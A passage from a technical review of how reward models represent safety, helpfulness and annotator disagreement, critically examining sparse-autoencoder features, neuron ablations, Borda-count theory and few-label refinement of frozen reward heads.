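MRMBench grades the severity of a harm but not its kind. An extension adds fairness and ethics, using GPT-4o to label answers from the same safety dataset. Probes on eight reward models scored 76.4% to 82.3% on fairness and 69.5% to 76.3% on ethics. But a generally harmful answer is likely to be both unfair and unethical, so a single signal for general harmfulness could produce both results.

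Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for finer distinctions without a label for each one. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two small Llama models, using about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activations at the ends of sentences.

To find features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on preferred answers, h⁺, with its total on rejected ones, h⁻:

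s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C were 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 would score 200/500, or 0.4. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and kept 32 that received a 5.

GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings exactly for more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features and never differed by more than 2 points. This is good evidence for the safety-relevance ratings, but not for the descriptions of individual features, which would distinguish one harm from another.

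Some of those descriptions sound specific, such as data privacy, harmful stereotypes, insulting language, and cybercrime and hacking. Others are less clear. One feature is listed as associated with unsafe answers, although GPT-4o described its texts as promoting respect, consent and safety. It may respond to any discussion of harm, whether the answer encourages the harm or warns against it. The cybercrime feature may not separate hacking from fraud, since its examples include a question about defrauding buyers in online marketplaces.

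Shi and colleagues tested whether a feature affects the score in one small experiment. They multiplied the feature's activation by five while the reward model scored 20 pairs of answers about safety and 20 from ordinary chat. The scores of the preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 for the safety pairs and 0.02 for the chat pairs. In one safety pair, the preferred answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected answer's score didn't change.

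This suggests that the reward model uses the feature, mostly where safety is at stake. But it seems to be a general feature of safe answers, because GPT-4o's description of it covers refusals and the discouragement of violence, hate speech, misinformation and unethical behaviour. An experiment to test whether the model treats harms separately would need to change, for instance, the cybercrime feature and compare the effects on answers about hacking and about violence.

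The researchers also used all 32 features together to choose which training comparisons to change or remove. Changing the comparisons that ranked highest for safety made newly trained reward models much worse at judging safety but had little effect on their chat scores. Removing the 4% that ranked lowest raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. So the features pick out comparisons that matter for safety in particular. Because the ranking sums the features into one number, it can't show whether the reward model treats different harms differently.

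### A score built from features

In an ordinary reward model, a researcher has to work out how each feature affects the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model in which this is visible. Their design, called SARM, replaces the later layers of a Llama model with the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. The reward is then a weighted sum of the feature activations:

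r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is feature i's activation at the end of the answer, and wᵢ is the feature's learned weight. The study and SAFER share several researchers, so they are not fully independent.

The researchers first trained the autoencoder on general web text. They then froze its encoder and trained the weights, together with the layers below, on ordinary preference comparisons. Finally, they collected texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what those texts had in common.

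| Feature | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Subjects of the sample texts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | Chemistry, code, mathematics |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | Privacy, equality |
| Violence and crime | −5.76 | Weapons, explosives |
| Instructions for illegal actions | −5.46 | Fraud, spying on a colleague, choking |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Suicide, card theft, destroying evidence |
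| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | Theft, identity theft |

The signs of the weights make sense, and the model uses more than a single feature for good or bad answers. But most of the harm features combine several kinds of harm. The feature for illegal instructions responds to fraud, spying and physical violence, which suggests that it detects step-by-step advice on doing something wrong. Only the violence feature comes close to representing a specific kind of harm, and according to GPT-4o, some of its texts were about cultural references or safety equipment.

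A difference in weights alone doesn't show that SARM penalizes one harm more than another. An answer loses wᵢzᵢ points for each active feature, so the penalty also depends on how strongly the feature is active and which others are active with it. Comparing total scores for fraud and weapons answers of similar severity would be more informative.

To test whether they could adjust the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of rewards for all other answers barely changed.

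Part of this result follows from the formula, because multiplying a weight by m changes the reward by (m − 1)wᵢzᵢ, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. The experiment therefore mainly shows where the feature is active. The group whose rewards barely changed included rejected answers to the same safety prompts, so the feature probably responds to a safe reply more than to a harmful subject. However, the researchers pooled those rejected answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which could hide a small change in the rejected answers' rewards. Like the SAFER experiment, this one changed a single general safety feature.

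SARM also shows that a reward model can work well when its score is computed from such features. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while a conventional Llama reward model nearly twice its size scored 71.8. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised encoder replaced the trained one. But SARM's design requires the score to depend on these features, so these results are little evidence that an ordinary reward model organises its preferences the same way.

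### What the reward head uses

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for analysing ordinary reward models. The library starts from the formula r = w·h plus a constant, where r is the score, h is the final activation and w is a weight vector, so only the component of h along w affects the score.

Nadaf computed directions for six concepts in two 8-billion-parameter reward models. In the first, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, their cosine similarities with w ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. These are well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But even for agreement, the part along w accounts for only 0.34², or about 12%, of the direction's squared length. If the direction was computed from final activations, the other 88% has no effect on the reward, although a probe could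 still use it.

Adding each concept direction to the activations changed Skywork's score linearly, by 0.711 to 1.002 points per unit. Nadaf treats this as causal evidence, but it adds little information beyond the cosines. For all six concepts, the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0, as it would be if each slope were just the cosine multiplied by the length of w.

It is also unclear what the directions represent. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both directions have a positive cosine with w. When Nadaf instead compared pairs of written answers, Skywork scored the more confident answer lower, although that test used only two pairs. The directions may partly capture something all the sample texts share, such as sounding like a carefully written answer.

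In the second model, ArmoRM, the cosines with w were much smaller, from −0.052 to 0.080. ArmoRM has 19 scores for qualities such as honesty and safety, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The library uses the average of the 19 score directions as w, so a concept could strongly affect one score and still have a low cosine with w.

Nadaf also compared the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Their cosines with each other ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM, so the models represent the four qualities differently but with substantial overlap. The reward direction w probably doesn't explain this overlap by itself. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with w and share nothing else, their cosine with each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The models may have a broader representation of a good answer, only part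 of which affects the score.

The formula can also divide a score among the parts of a network. Each layer adds its output to the final activation, and the part of that output along w is the layer's direct contribution to the reward. The last few layers contributed most in both models. In Skywork, nearly the same parts of the network contributed most for all four qualities. The overlap was much lower in ArmoRM, which fits its separate scores.

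But a part's direct contribution was a poor guide to how much the reward changed when Nadaf swapped that part's activations between a preferred and a rejected answer. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the largest effect in Skywork came from the first layer, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Swapping activations that early replaces much of the information about the answer's words, and every later layer then uses the replacement.

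The experiment used only one pair of answers per quality, so the exact correlations mean little. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that later layers can turn one direction into another. A difference perpendicular to w is certain to have no effect on the reward only when it is in the final activation.

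## Reward models trained on conflicting preferences

Reward models often learn from conflicting comparisons. An annotator judging helpfulness may prefer a detailed answer to a risky question, while one judging harmlessness may prefer a refusal. The reward model has to fit both choices with one score. Its network might represent the two preferences separately and apply each where appropriate, or its score might be a compromise between them.

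### Training on one objective or both

HH-RLHF is a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons between an AI assistant's replies. In one part, annotators chose the more helpful reply, and in the other, the less harmful one. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on the helpful part, the harmless part or both. They started from six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the SmolLM2 family. They trained each combination of language model and training data with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models.

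They tested these models on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks. In each task, the model should score a good answer above one or more worse ones. The table shows average accuracy on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. The last column averages the other two.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
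| Helpful | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Harmless | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

A model that always preferred the refusal would score 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%. The specialised models nearly follow blanket rules of this kind, one preferring answers and the other refusals. The mixed models were the only ones whose training data required them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the only ones that did so reasonably well.

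The mixed models preferred the refusal for 87.0% of offensive requests but only 41.6% of dangerous ones. This gap could come from the kind of harm or from the style of the competing answers.

Training on both objectives lowered scores, but by amounts that varied greatly between models. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the smallest SmolLM2 model scored 64.4% after mixed training, compared with just over 70% for each specialised version. The largest scored 73.2%, compared with 73.8% and 74.5%. On the benchmark tasks, the largest SmolLM2 model scored only about half a point lower on each group than the matching specialised version. GPT-2 Large did not benefit from its size in the same way, so something besides the number of parameters must matter.

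### Behavioural retention

To measure how much the mixed models kept from the specialised ones, Tanwar and Atanasova defined *behavioural retention*:

retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|

Here M, H and S are the sets of test cases that the mixed, helpful and harmless models score correctly. If the two specialised models get 80 cases right between them and the mixed model gets 60 of those right, retention is 0.75.

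Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks. It was high for ordinary instruction-following, reaching 0.96 on one task, and for refusing offensive requests, at 0.87. It was much lower on tasks that require closer judgement, ranging from 0.24 to 0.48 on four adversarial tasks in which the worse answer looks appealing. The researchers conclude that mixed training preserves coarse behaviour and weakens subtler behaviour.

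Two plain refusal tasks also had low retention, which makes the contrast less clear. Retention was 0.43 for dangerous requests and 0.33 for Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline.

Retention is also hard to interpret when the specialised models follow opposite rules. If one always prefers a refusal and the other always prefers an answer, then for every pair, one of them is right, so H ∪ S contains every case and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. In seven of the eight harmlessness tasks, retention was within 4 points of the mixed models' accuracy. Low retention therefore mostly shows that the mixed models did badly on a task, not that they lost an ability that one of the specialised models had.

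On the adversarial tasks, the harmless models were right 64% to 74% of the time and the helpful models 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to superficially helpful answers. But on a standard instruction-following task, the harmless models were right 16% of the time and the helpful models 96%. The harmless models may have preferred whichever answer looked less helpful, which is usually correct on the adversarial tasks but usually wrong elsewhere. If so, the mixed models lost a bias that happened to suit the adversarial tasks.

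Even when the mixed models made the right choice, their scores were closer to zero. Conflicting labels could produce this directly. If a share p of comparisons favours one answer over another, the score gap that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is log(p/(1 − p)). This gap is about 4.6 when 99% of comparisons favour the same answer and about 0.4 when 60% do.

### Neurons for each objective

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked inside the networks at individual *neurons*, which here means single entries in the wide middle layer of each processing block. They scored each neuron by its average activation on a dataset:

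s = average of a(x) over all texts x

A helpful model's helpfulness neurons are the 10% of its neurons with the highest scores on helpful data. Harmlessness neurons were identified in the same way.

Setting the harmless model's harmlessness neurons to zero lowered its accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest requests it should refuse and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% on those it should answer. The helpful model showed the reverse pattern. The researchers infer that each set of neurons supports its own objective and often suppresses the other.

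A simpler explanation is that the ablation weakened each model's blanket rule. In nearly every two-answer task, accuracies above 50% fell and accuracies below 50% rose, as they would if the models had moved towards guessing. The average of the harmless model's two XSTest figures stayed at 52%. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the scores clustered closer to zero after ablation, which fits this explanation.

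Choosing neurons by their activation adds to the uncertainty. A highly active neuron does not necessarily represent an objective, and setting it to zero disturbs the network more than zeroing a less active one. The researchers found that zeroing highly active neurons had a larger effect than zeroing random neurons or those that had changed most from a base model, but the larger disturbance could account for this.

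### Shared neurons

About half of the neurons identified for either helpfulness or harmlessness were identified for both. Two random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer overlapped by 30% on this measure. This baseline is high because the identified neurons cluster in the later layers. Random sets spread evenly over the network would overlap by only about 5%.

The baseline still leaves out an important cause of overlap, because both specialised models in each pair started from the same pretrained network. Some of that network's neurons are probably active on almost any conversation, and they would appear on both lists even if neither training objective had affected them. Comparing the lists with the original network's most active neurons would show how much of the overlap came from training.

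The published figures are also inconsistent. The study reports that the shared neurons make up under 5% of the network, but two lists that each contain 10% of the neurons would share 6.7% if their overlap were one half, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list. If they shared 5%, the overlap would be 5/15, or 33%, barely above the random baseline.

To see what the shared neurons do, the researchers ablated them in the mixed models and separately ablated the neurons that appeared on only one list.

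| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter most in total. But they are probably also the most active, and there are more of them if the overlap really is one half.

Ablating the harmlessness-only neurons lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on XSTest requests the model should refuse and raised it by 6.2 points on those it should answer. The two changes nearly cancel in the average, but these neurons seem to shift the mixed model towards refusing. Part of the network therefore has a small, selective effect on one objective.

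### Copying activations between models

Shared neurons could represent features that both objectives need, or the two objectives could use the same neurons in incompatible ways. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this by *patching*, which here means copying activations from one specialised model into the mixed model:

1. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model and recorded whether the mixed model's accuracy on a task rose or fell.
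2. They did the same with activations from the harmless model.
3. They scored the result +1 if both changes went in the same direction, −1 if they went in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

On harmlessness tasks, patching the shared neurons gave an average score of −0.50, while patching random neurons or neurons from only one list gave +0.375. The two specialised models therefore tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions through the neurons they shared. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were close to zero, at −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones.

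This is some evidence of conflict over harmlessness. The researchers make the stronger claim that the shared neurons hold incompatible representations, but they patched all of them at once, so some neurons could promote refusing and others answering without any single neuron having two conflicting uses. The score also counts a tiny change as much as a large one.

The study's broader limit is scale. Its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the 8-billion-parameter reward models in the probing studies, and it combined the objectives with almost no difficulty. Less resource-intensive training methods would have allowed larger models, but the researchers avoided them to keep every weight trainable and the internal comparison simple.

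### Hidden context

A larger reward model can't resolve every conflict between annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing error of judgement. If two annotators disagree about the same pair of answers, the reward model receives the same text both times and must give each answer the same score both times.

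Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the theorem again using the sum of an answer's win shares instead of the average, which gives the same ranking.

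Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The win shares are:

- A beats B for 60% of annotators and C for 60%, which adds up to 1.2.
- B beats A for 40% and C for 100%, which adds up to 1.4.
- C beats A for 40% and B for nobody, which adds up to 0.4.

The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The traditional Borda rule gives the same totals, with two points for first place, one for second and none for last.

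This happens because the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted win shares have the same total as its actual win shares, so an answer with a higher total needs a higher score. Solving these equations for the example gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, though this calculation is not the researchers' own.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
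| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A add up to 1.2, as they should, but none of the three matches the data. A single score per answer can't reproduce these percentages, so training spreads the error across all three pairs.

B ranks first only because C is included. Without C, A would win with 60%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a version of the Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it is sampled for comparison. With those weights, A ranks above B whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers. The same people's opinions can therefore produce a different winner if the developer collects a different mix of answers.

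### What the theorem does and doesn't imply

There is a case for ranking B first, because no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda winner can lose to an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as B loses to A here. Whether that is a fault depends on what a developer wants from a collective decision.

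The averaging also preserves agreement, so a rule that all annotators share can survive even when they disagree about much else. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the theorem to pairs that are ranked the same way in every hidden context. If everyone prefers B to C, B must have the higher Borda count, so the reward model ranks B above C.

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that they are trained on a sparse sample of comparisons and generalise across prompts using a limited family of functions. Borda count therefore indicates what pooled training tends towards, but it doesn't give the score of a particular answer.

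Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified cases where the averaging does little harm. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's value, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are wealthy students who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Comparisons record that most users dislike the information, but not that it matters a great deal to the rest.

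### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of values for each answer. One version outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ. When annotators prefer answer a to answer b, its loss is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

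Such a model can reproduce all three percentages in the three-answer example exactly if it assigns B a value of 2, C a value of 1, and A a 60% chance of having a value of 3 and a 40% chance of having a value of 0. A's wide spread also correctly identifies it as the answer people disagree about.

But the fit would be just as good if A had a 60% chance of being worth 10. A's average value would then be 6, well above B's, instead of 1.8, which is just below it. Comparisons record only which answer wins, so they can't distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context.

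They tested the approach on HH-RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but first had to change the data. The input didn't state which objective applied, but the prompt usually revealed it, since most prompts in the harmless part were attempts to get harmful replies. A reward model trained on the original labels therefore scored replies to those prompts by harmfulness and other replies by helpfulness. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite objective.

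Tanwar and Atanasova trained on HH-RLHF without describing any such change, so their mixed models could probably also infer the objective from many prompts. The interference in the smaller models may therefore come more from limited capacity or training than from an unavoidable conflict in the data, which would explain why the largest SmolLM2 model had so little of it.

In their experiments on the relabelled data, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs. One trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

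Using average scores, the distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary one, ranking the harmful reply higher in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs. They did better when the researchers instead compared the 1st percentile of each score distribution, which penalises replies with a wide spread. If a harmful reply has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, its 1st percentile is about −2.7. A safe reply with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −0.2, so it ranks higher. Using the 1st percentile reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was about 2 points lower than the ordinary model's.

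The spread also showed the conflict across the whole dataset. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in value an answer's text could explain, where a lower share means more hidden context. In the version with averages and standard deviations, the share was 0.89 for helpful data, 0.77 for harmless data and 0.53 for both together.

The method therefore identified which answers had conflicting labels, without any input indicating that there were two objectives. It did not identify the objectives, since a wide spread could reflect a disagreement over safety or over length, and the model has no separate score for each side.

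### Real disagreements

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on real disagreements between annotators, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In the samples the researchers examined by hand, verbosity contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while disputes over whether to comply or refuse contributed to only about 5%. Factual errors and other faults contributed to 14% and 24%, so not every disagreement reflects a difference in values.

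The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers did not reveal whether annotators disagreed about them, though in principle a small gap could signal disagreement. When researchers used the gap to separate strongly divisive pairs from pairs with high agreement, six models and training methods gave ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not fix this.

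Siththaranjan and colleagues' version with averages and standard deviations scored 0.55 and 0.57 for detecting disagreement on the two datasets. It predicted which answer annotators preferred with 53% and 57% accuracy, compared with roughly 65% to 68% for ordinary reward models trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, and to allow for annotators judging similar answers alike. Their version matched the ordinary models' accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 for detecting disagreement. A classifier that predicted the full spread of annotators' ratings scored 0.65 on the one dataset that had such ratings. Distributional models can therefore detect real disagreement, but not very reliably.

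Later theoretical work suggests that better models won't be enough without richer data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result that pairwise preferences alone can't identify hidden types of annotator. For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another population, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two populations, but asking each person to rank all three answers would.

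A 50–50 split can occur when two groups have opposite preferences, or when everyone considers two answers equally good but has to pick one. The labels can look the same in both cases, so the split alone doesn't show whether people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in comparisons reflects lasting differences between people, ties that a forced choice conceals, or both.

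### Missing or averaged away

A reward model can therefore fail to express a distinction either because its activations don't contain it or because its reward head averages it away. Suppose a network represents an answer's helpfulness and harmlessness as two coordinates, and pooled training gives the reward head the weights (0.6, 0.4). An answer at (2, 0) and an answer at (0, 3) both score 1.2, although the activations still distinguish them. A head with weights (1, 0) would rank the first answer higher, and one with weights (0, 1) would rank the second higher.

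If earlier layers had instead turned both answers into the same final activation, (1.2, 0), no reward head could separate them. Recovering the distinction would require changing the network or using activations from an earlier layer.

A reward model can lose information in its scores or in its activations, and evidence about one loss doesn't settle the other. The Borda theorem concerns only the scores and would hold even if the activations preserved every detail of the text, while probes for separate qualities test only the activations. Tanwar and Atanasova's accuracy figures could reflect either loss, because they did not train new heads on the frozen mixed models to test whether the activations still supported the specialised models' judgements.

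A reward model's activations can represent that an answer is long, detailed or risky, but even perfect activations would not show who prefers such answers, because the text doesn't identify the anonymous annotators. To score answers separately for two groups, a developer would also need to know which comparisons came from which group, or at least have a few examples of each group's choices.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) tries to extract many preferences from ordinary comparisons without such labels. It splits them into 2,048 or 4,096 perpendicular directions, each of which acts as a separate reward head. This suggests that comparisons contain more structure than one score can express. But the method returns perpendicular directions whether or not people's preferences divide that way, and the researchers did not check what each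 direction represents. They acknowledge that the last hundred might be mostly noise.

The first loss can also cause the second. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) shows that when a model maps different queries to the same internal representation, it behaves as if the query were hidden context, and training on comparisons averages over the queries by Borda count. In the paper's example, one strategy has the highest total value across three queries but comes first on none of them, so a strategy with a lower total value wins. The query text contained the information needed to resolve the conflict, but the network had discarded it.

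## Attempts to refine a coarse value after training

The information a coarse label leaves out becomes useful when someone wants to change the label. A developer whose model refuses everything to do with fraud may want it to help banks prevent fraud, or a company may want a reward model that rewards humour in one product and rigour in another. Either can retrain the network on finer labels, or freeze it and learn a new way to read its activations.

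### What refinement needs

Reading a frozen network in a new way works only under four conditions:

- The distinction is decodable from the activations.
- The decoding also works on cases unlike the ones used to fit it.
- The developer can connect the distinction to the model's decision.
- Someone supplies the new valuation.

A network's internal structure can meet the first three conditions but never the fourth. Even if its activations show that a request is about preventing fraud, they can't establish that the model should answer such requests.

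In the three-coordinate network from earlier, fraud requests have the activation (2, 1, 0) and weapons requests have (2, 0, 1). Suppose the value of answering a request is −x₁, and the network refuses when this value is below −1. Both kinds of request score −2, so the network refuses them. Now suppose the fraud requests come from banks that want sample scam messages for staff training, and the developer decides to allow them. Changing only the final weights can make the score −x₁ + 2x₂. The network then answers the banks' requests, which score 0, and still refuses the weapons requests, which score −2.

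Had the original training erased x₂ and x₃, both requests would have the activation (2, 0, 0), and no new head could separate them.

The new score also fails if x₂ tracks the vocabulary of fraud rather than the purpose of the request. The table compares the two possibilities.

| Request | Activation if x₂ tracks purpose | New score | Activation if x₂ tracks vocabulary | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
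| A bank wants a sample scam message | (2, 1, 0) | 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| A scammer wants a message to send | (2, 0, 0) | −2 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Someone wants an illegal weapon | (2, 0, 1) | −2 | (2, 0, 1) | −2 |
| Someone wants forged papers to buy a gun | (2, 0, 1) | −2 | (2, 1, 1) | 0 |

A developer who tested only the bank and illegal weapon cases would find no errors, whether or not x₂ tracks vocabulary. But if it does, the model will help the scammer and anyone whose weapons request also mentions forgery.

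### Few labels, many weights

Even when the coordinates mean what the developer thinks they mean, a few new labels don't settle the new score. Let its weights be a, b and c. Fraud must score 0 and weapons −2, so

2a + b = 0  and  2a + c = −2

These two equations have three unknowns, and both (−1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −2) satisfy them. The two sets of weights give the same scores for fraud and weapons but can give different scores for other requests. A malware request with the activation (2, 0, 0) scores −2 under the first set and 0 under the second, so the second set would make the network answer it, although the developer wanted an exception only for banks.

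A real reward head has thousands of weights, but a developer who has just changed a policy may have only a few labelled examples. Refinement methods therefore have to either limit how much must be learned from the labels or get more information from each one.

### Recombining the directions in a reward model

One way to limit the problem is to choose a modest number of candidate heads in advance and use the new labels only to weight them. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, whose perpendicular directions came up in connection with conflicting preferences, tests this on frozen reward models:

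1. For each of about 550,000 ordinary comparisons, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's final activation from the preferred answer's.
2. They found the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and treated the top 100 as separate reward heads.
3. For a new quality, such as humour, they took five comparisons that reflected it and computed each head's loss L on them.
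4. They gave each head a weight proportional to e^−L and added up the weighted heads.

If there were only two heads, with losses of 0.3 and 1.2, their weights would be 0.71 and 0.29. The result is a single new reward head, and the network below it does not change.

The test covered five qualities: user-friendliness, storytelling, creativity with language, scientific rigour and humour. The table shows average accuracy at picking the better answer. The single head is an ordinary one, trained on the same 550,000 comparisons. Where the researchers tried two kinds of random heads, the table shows the better result.

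| Frozen network | Single head | Random heads, reweighted | Principal components, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reward model, 2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 reward model, 8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 chat model, 9B | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

In the smaller reward model, the single head was right on user-friendliness only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. A new head using five comparisons raised that to 78.9%, and raised accuracy on humour from 69.0% to 97.5%. So the activations held distinctions that the coarse score didn't use.

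In the smaller reward model, random heads achieved about 70% of the improvement that the principal components did, so most of the gain there came from having varied heads and a few relevant labels. Variety seems necessary, because a set of heads that the researchers trained on the original comparisons reached only 72.1% with the same five labels. Heads trained on the same coarse signal probably produce similar scores, so reweighting them changes little.

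In the chat model, by contrast, random heads did worse than the single head, so the choice of directions mattered a good deal. The researchers report that their method beat the single head by 7.8% and 26% on two benchmarks, but those figures match its gains over random heads. Its gains over the single head were 9.4% and 6.7%. Even the 2B reward model supported better refinement than the larger chat model did, which may mean that coarse preference training makes unlabelled qualities easier to recover. This is only a guess, because the networks differ in more than their training.

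Five comparisons are close to the minimum, since the results were unstable with three. On a more general benchmark, the results stopped improving at about 15 comparisons.

The main results also leave out side effects, because each set of weights was scored only on the quality it was fitted to. Side effects seem likely, since the weights for scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with those for storytelling and −0.46 with those for ordinary chat. A head adapted to reward rigour may therefore get worse at judging conversation.

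### Letting people name and edit the valuation

A handful of comparisons can also mislead a model about what the person values. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wants small classes, but the choice fits a preference for names early in the alphabet just as well. As with the two equations in three unknowns, the data fit more than one explanation. The paper proposes putting the candidate explanations into words and asking the person about them.

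A language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. It compares options on each dimension, and the researchers fit a direction in the activations of a frozen text encoder that predicts the resulting scores. After each choice, a person sees what the model would infer from it and can correct the inference. The model then chooses a list of weights θ, one per dimension, that minimises

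(loss on the choices) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²

where θ̄ is the list of weights that the corrections imply. A larger λ keeps all the weights small, and a larger μ makes the corrections count for more against the choices.

About 450 people made 20 choices each between responses to moral dilemmas, and about 450 others did the same with films. The ten named directions alone predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten principal components did about as well as the named directions for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. Using named directions instead of principal components therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but much of the gain over random directions doesn't depend on having names.

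The names let people edit the inferences, with mixed benefit. Letting people keep or delete each inference raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but lowered it by 0.7 points for films. Letting them choose a level from "skip" to "love" added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to work from.

People preferred the edited profile of their tastes in every version of the experiment, including the one where editing didn't improve accuracy. They may have liked a description they had helped to write, or the edits may express what they would like to value, in which case their past choices are the wrong standard. For example, someone who says they want to watch fewer action films isn't making a mistake. A developer who asks for a new valuation has to decide which explanation to trust, and measuring the network won't settle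 the question.

The evidence also does not cover reward models. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a general text encoder, so they did not test what survives preference training. When they applied the method to chatbot answers, the named dimensions captured only 6.2% of the variation between answers, about a seventh of what the same number of principal components would capture. They ran no experiment with people on those answers.

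### A small head against a retrained network

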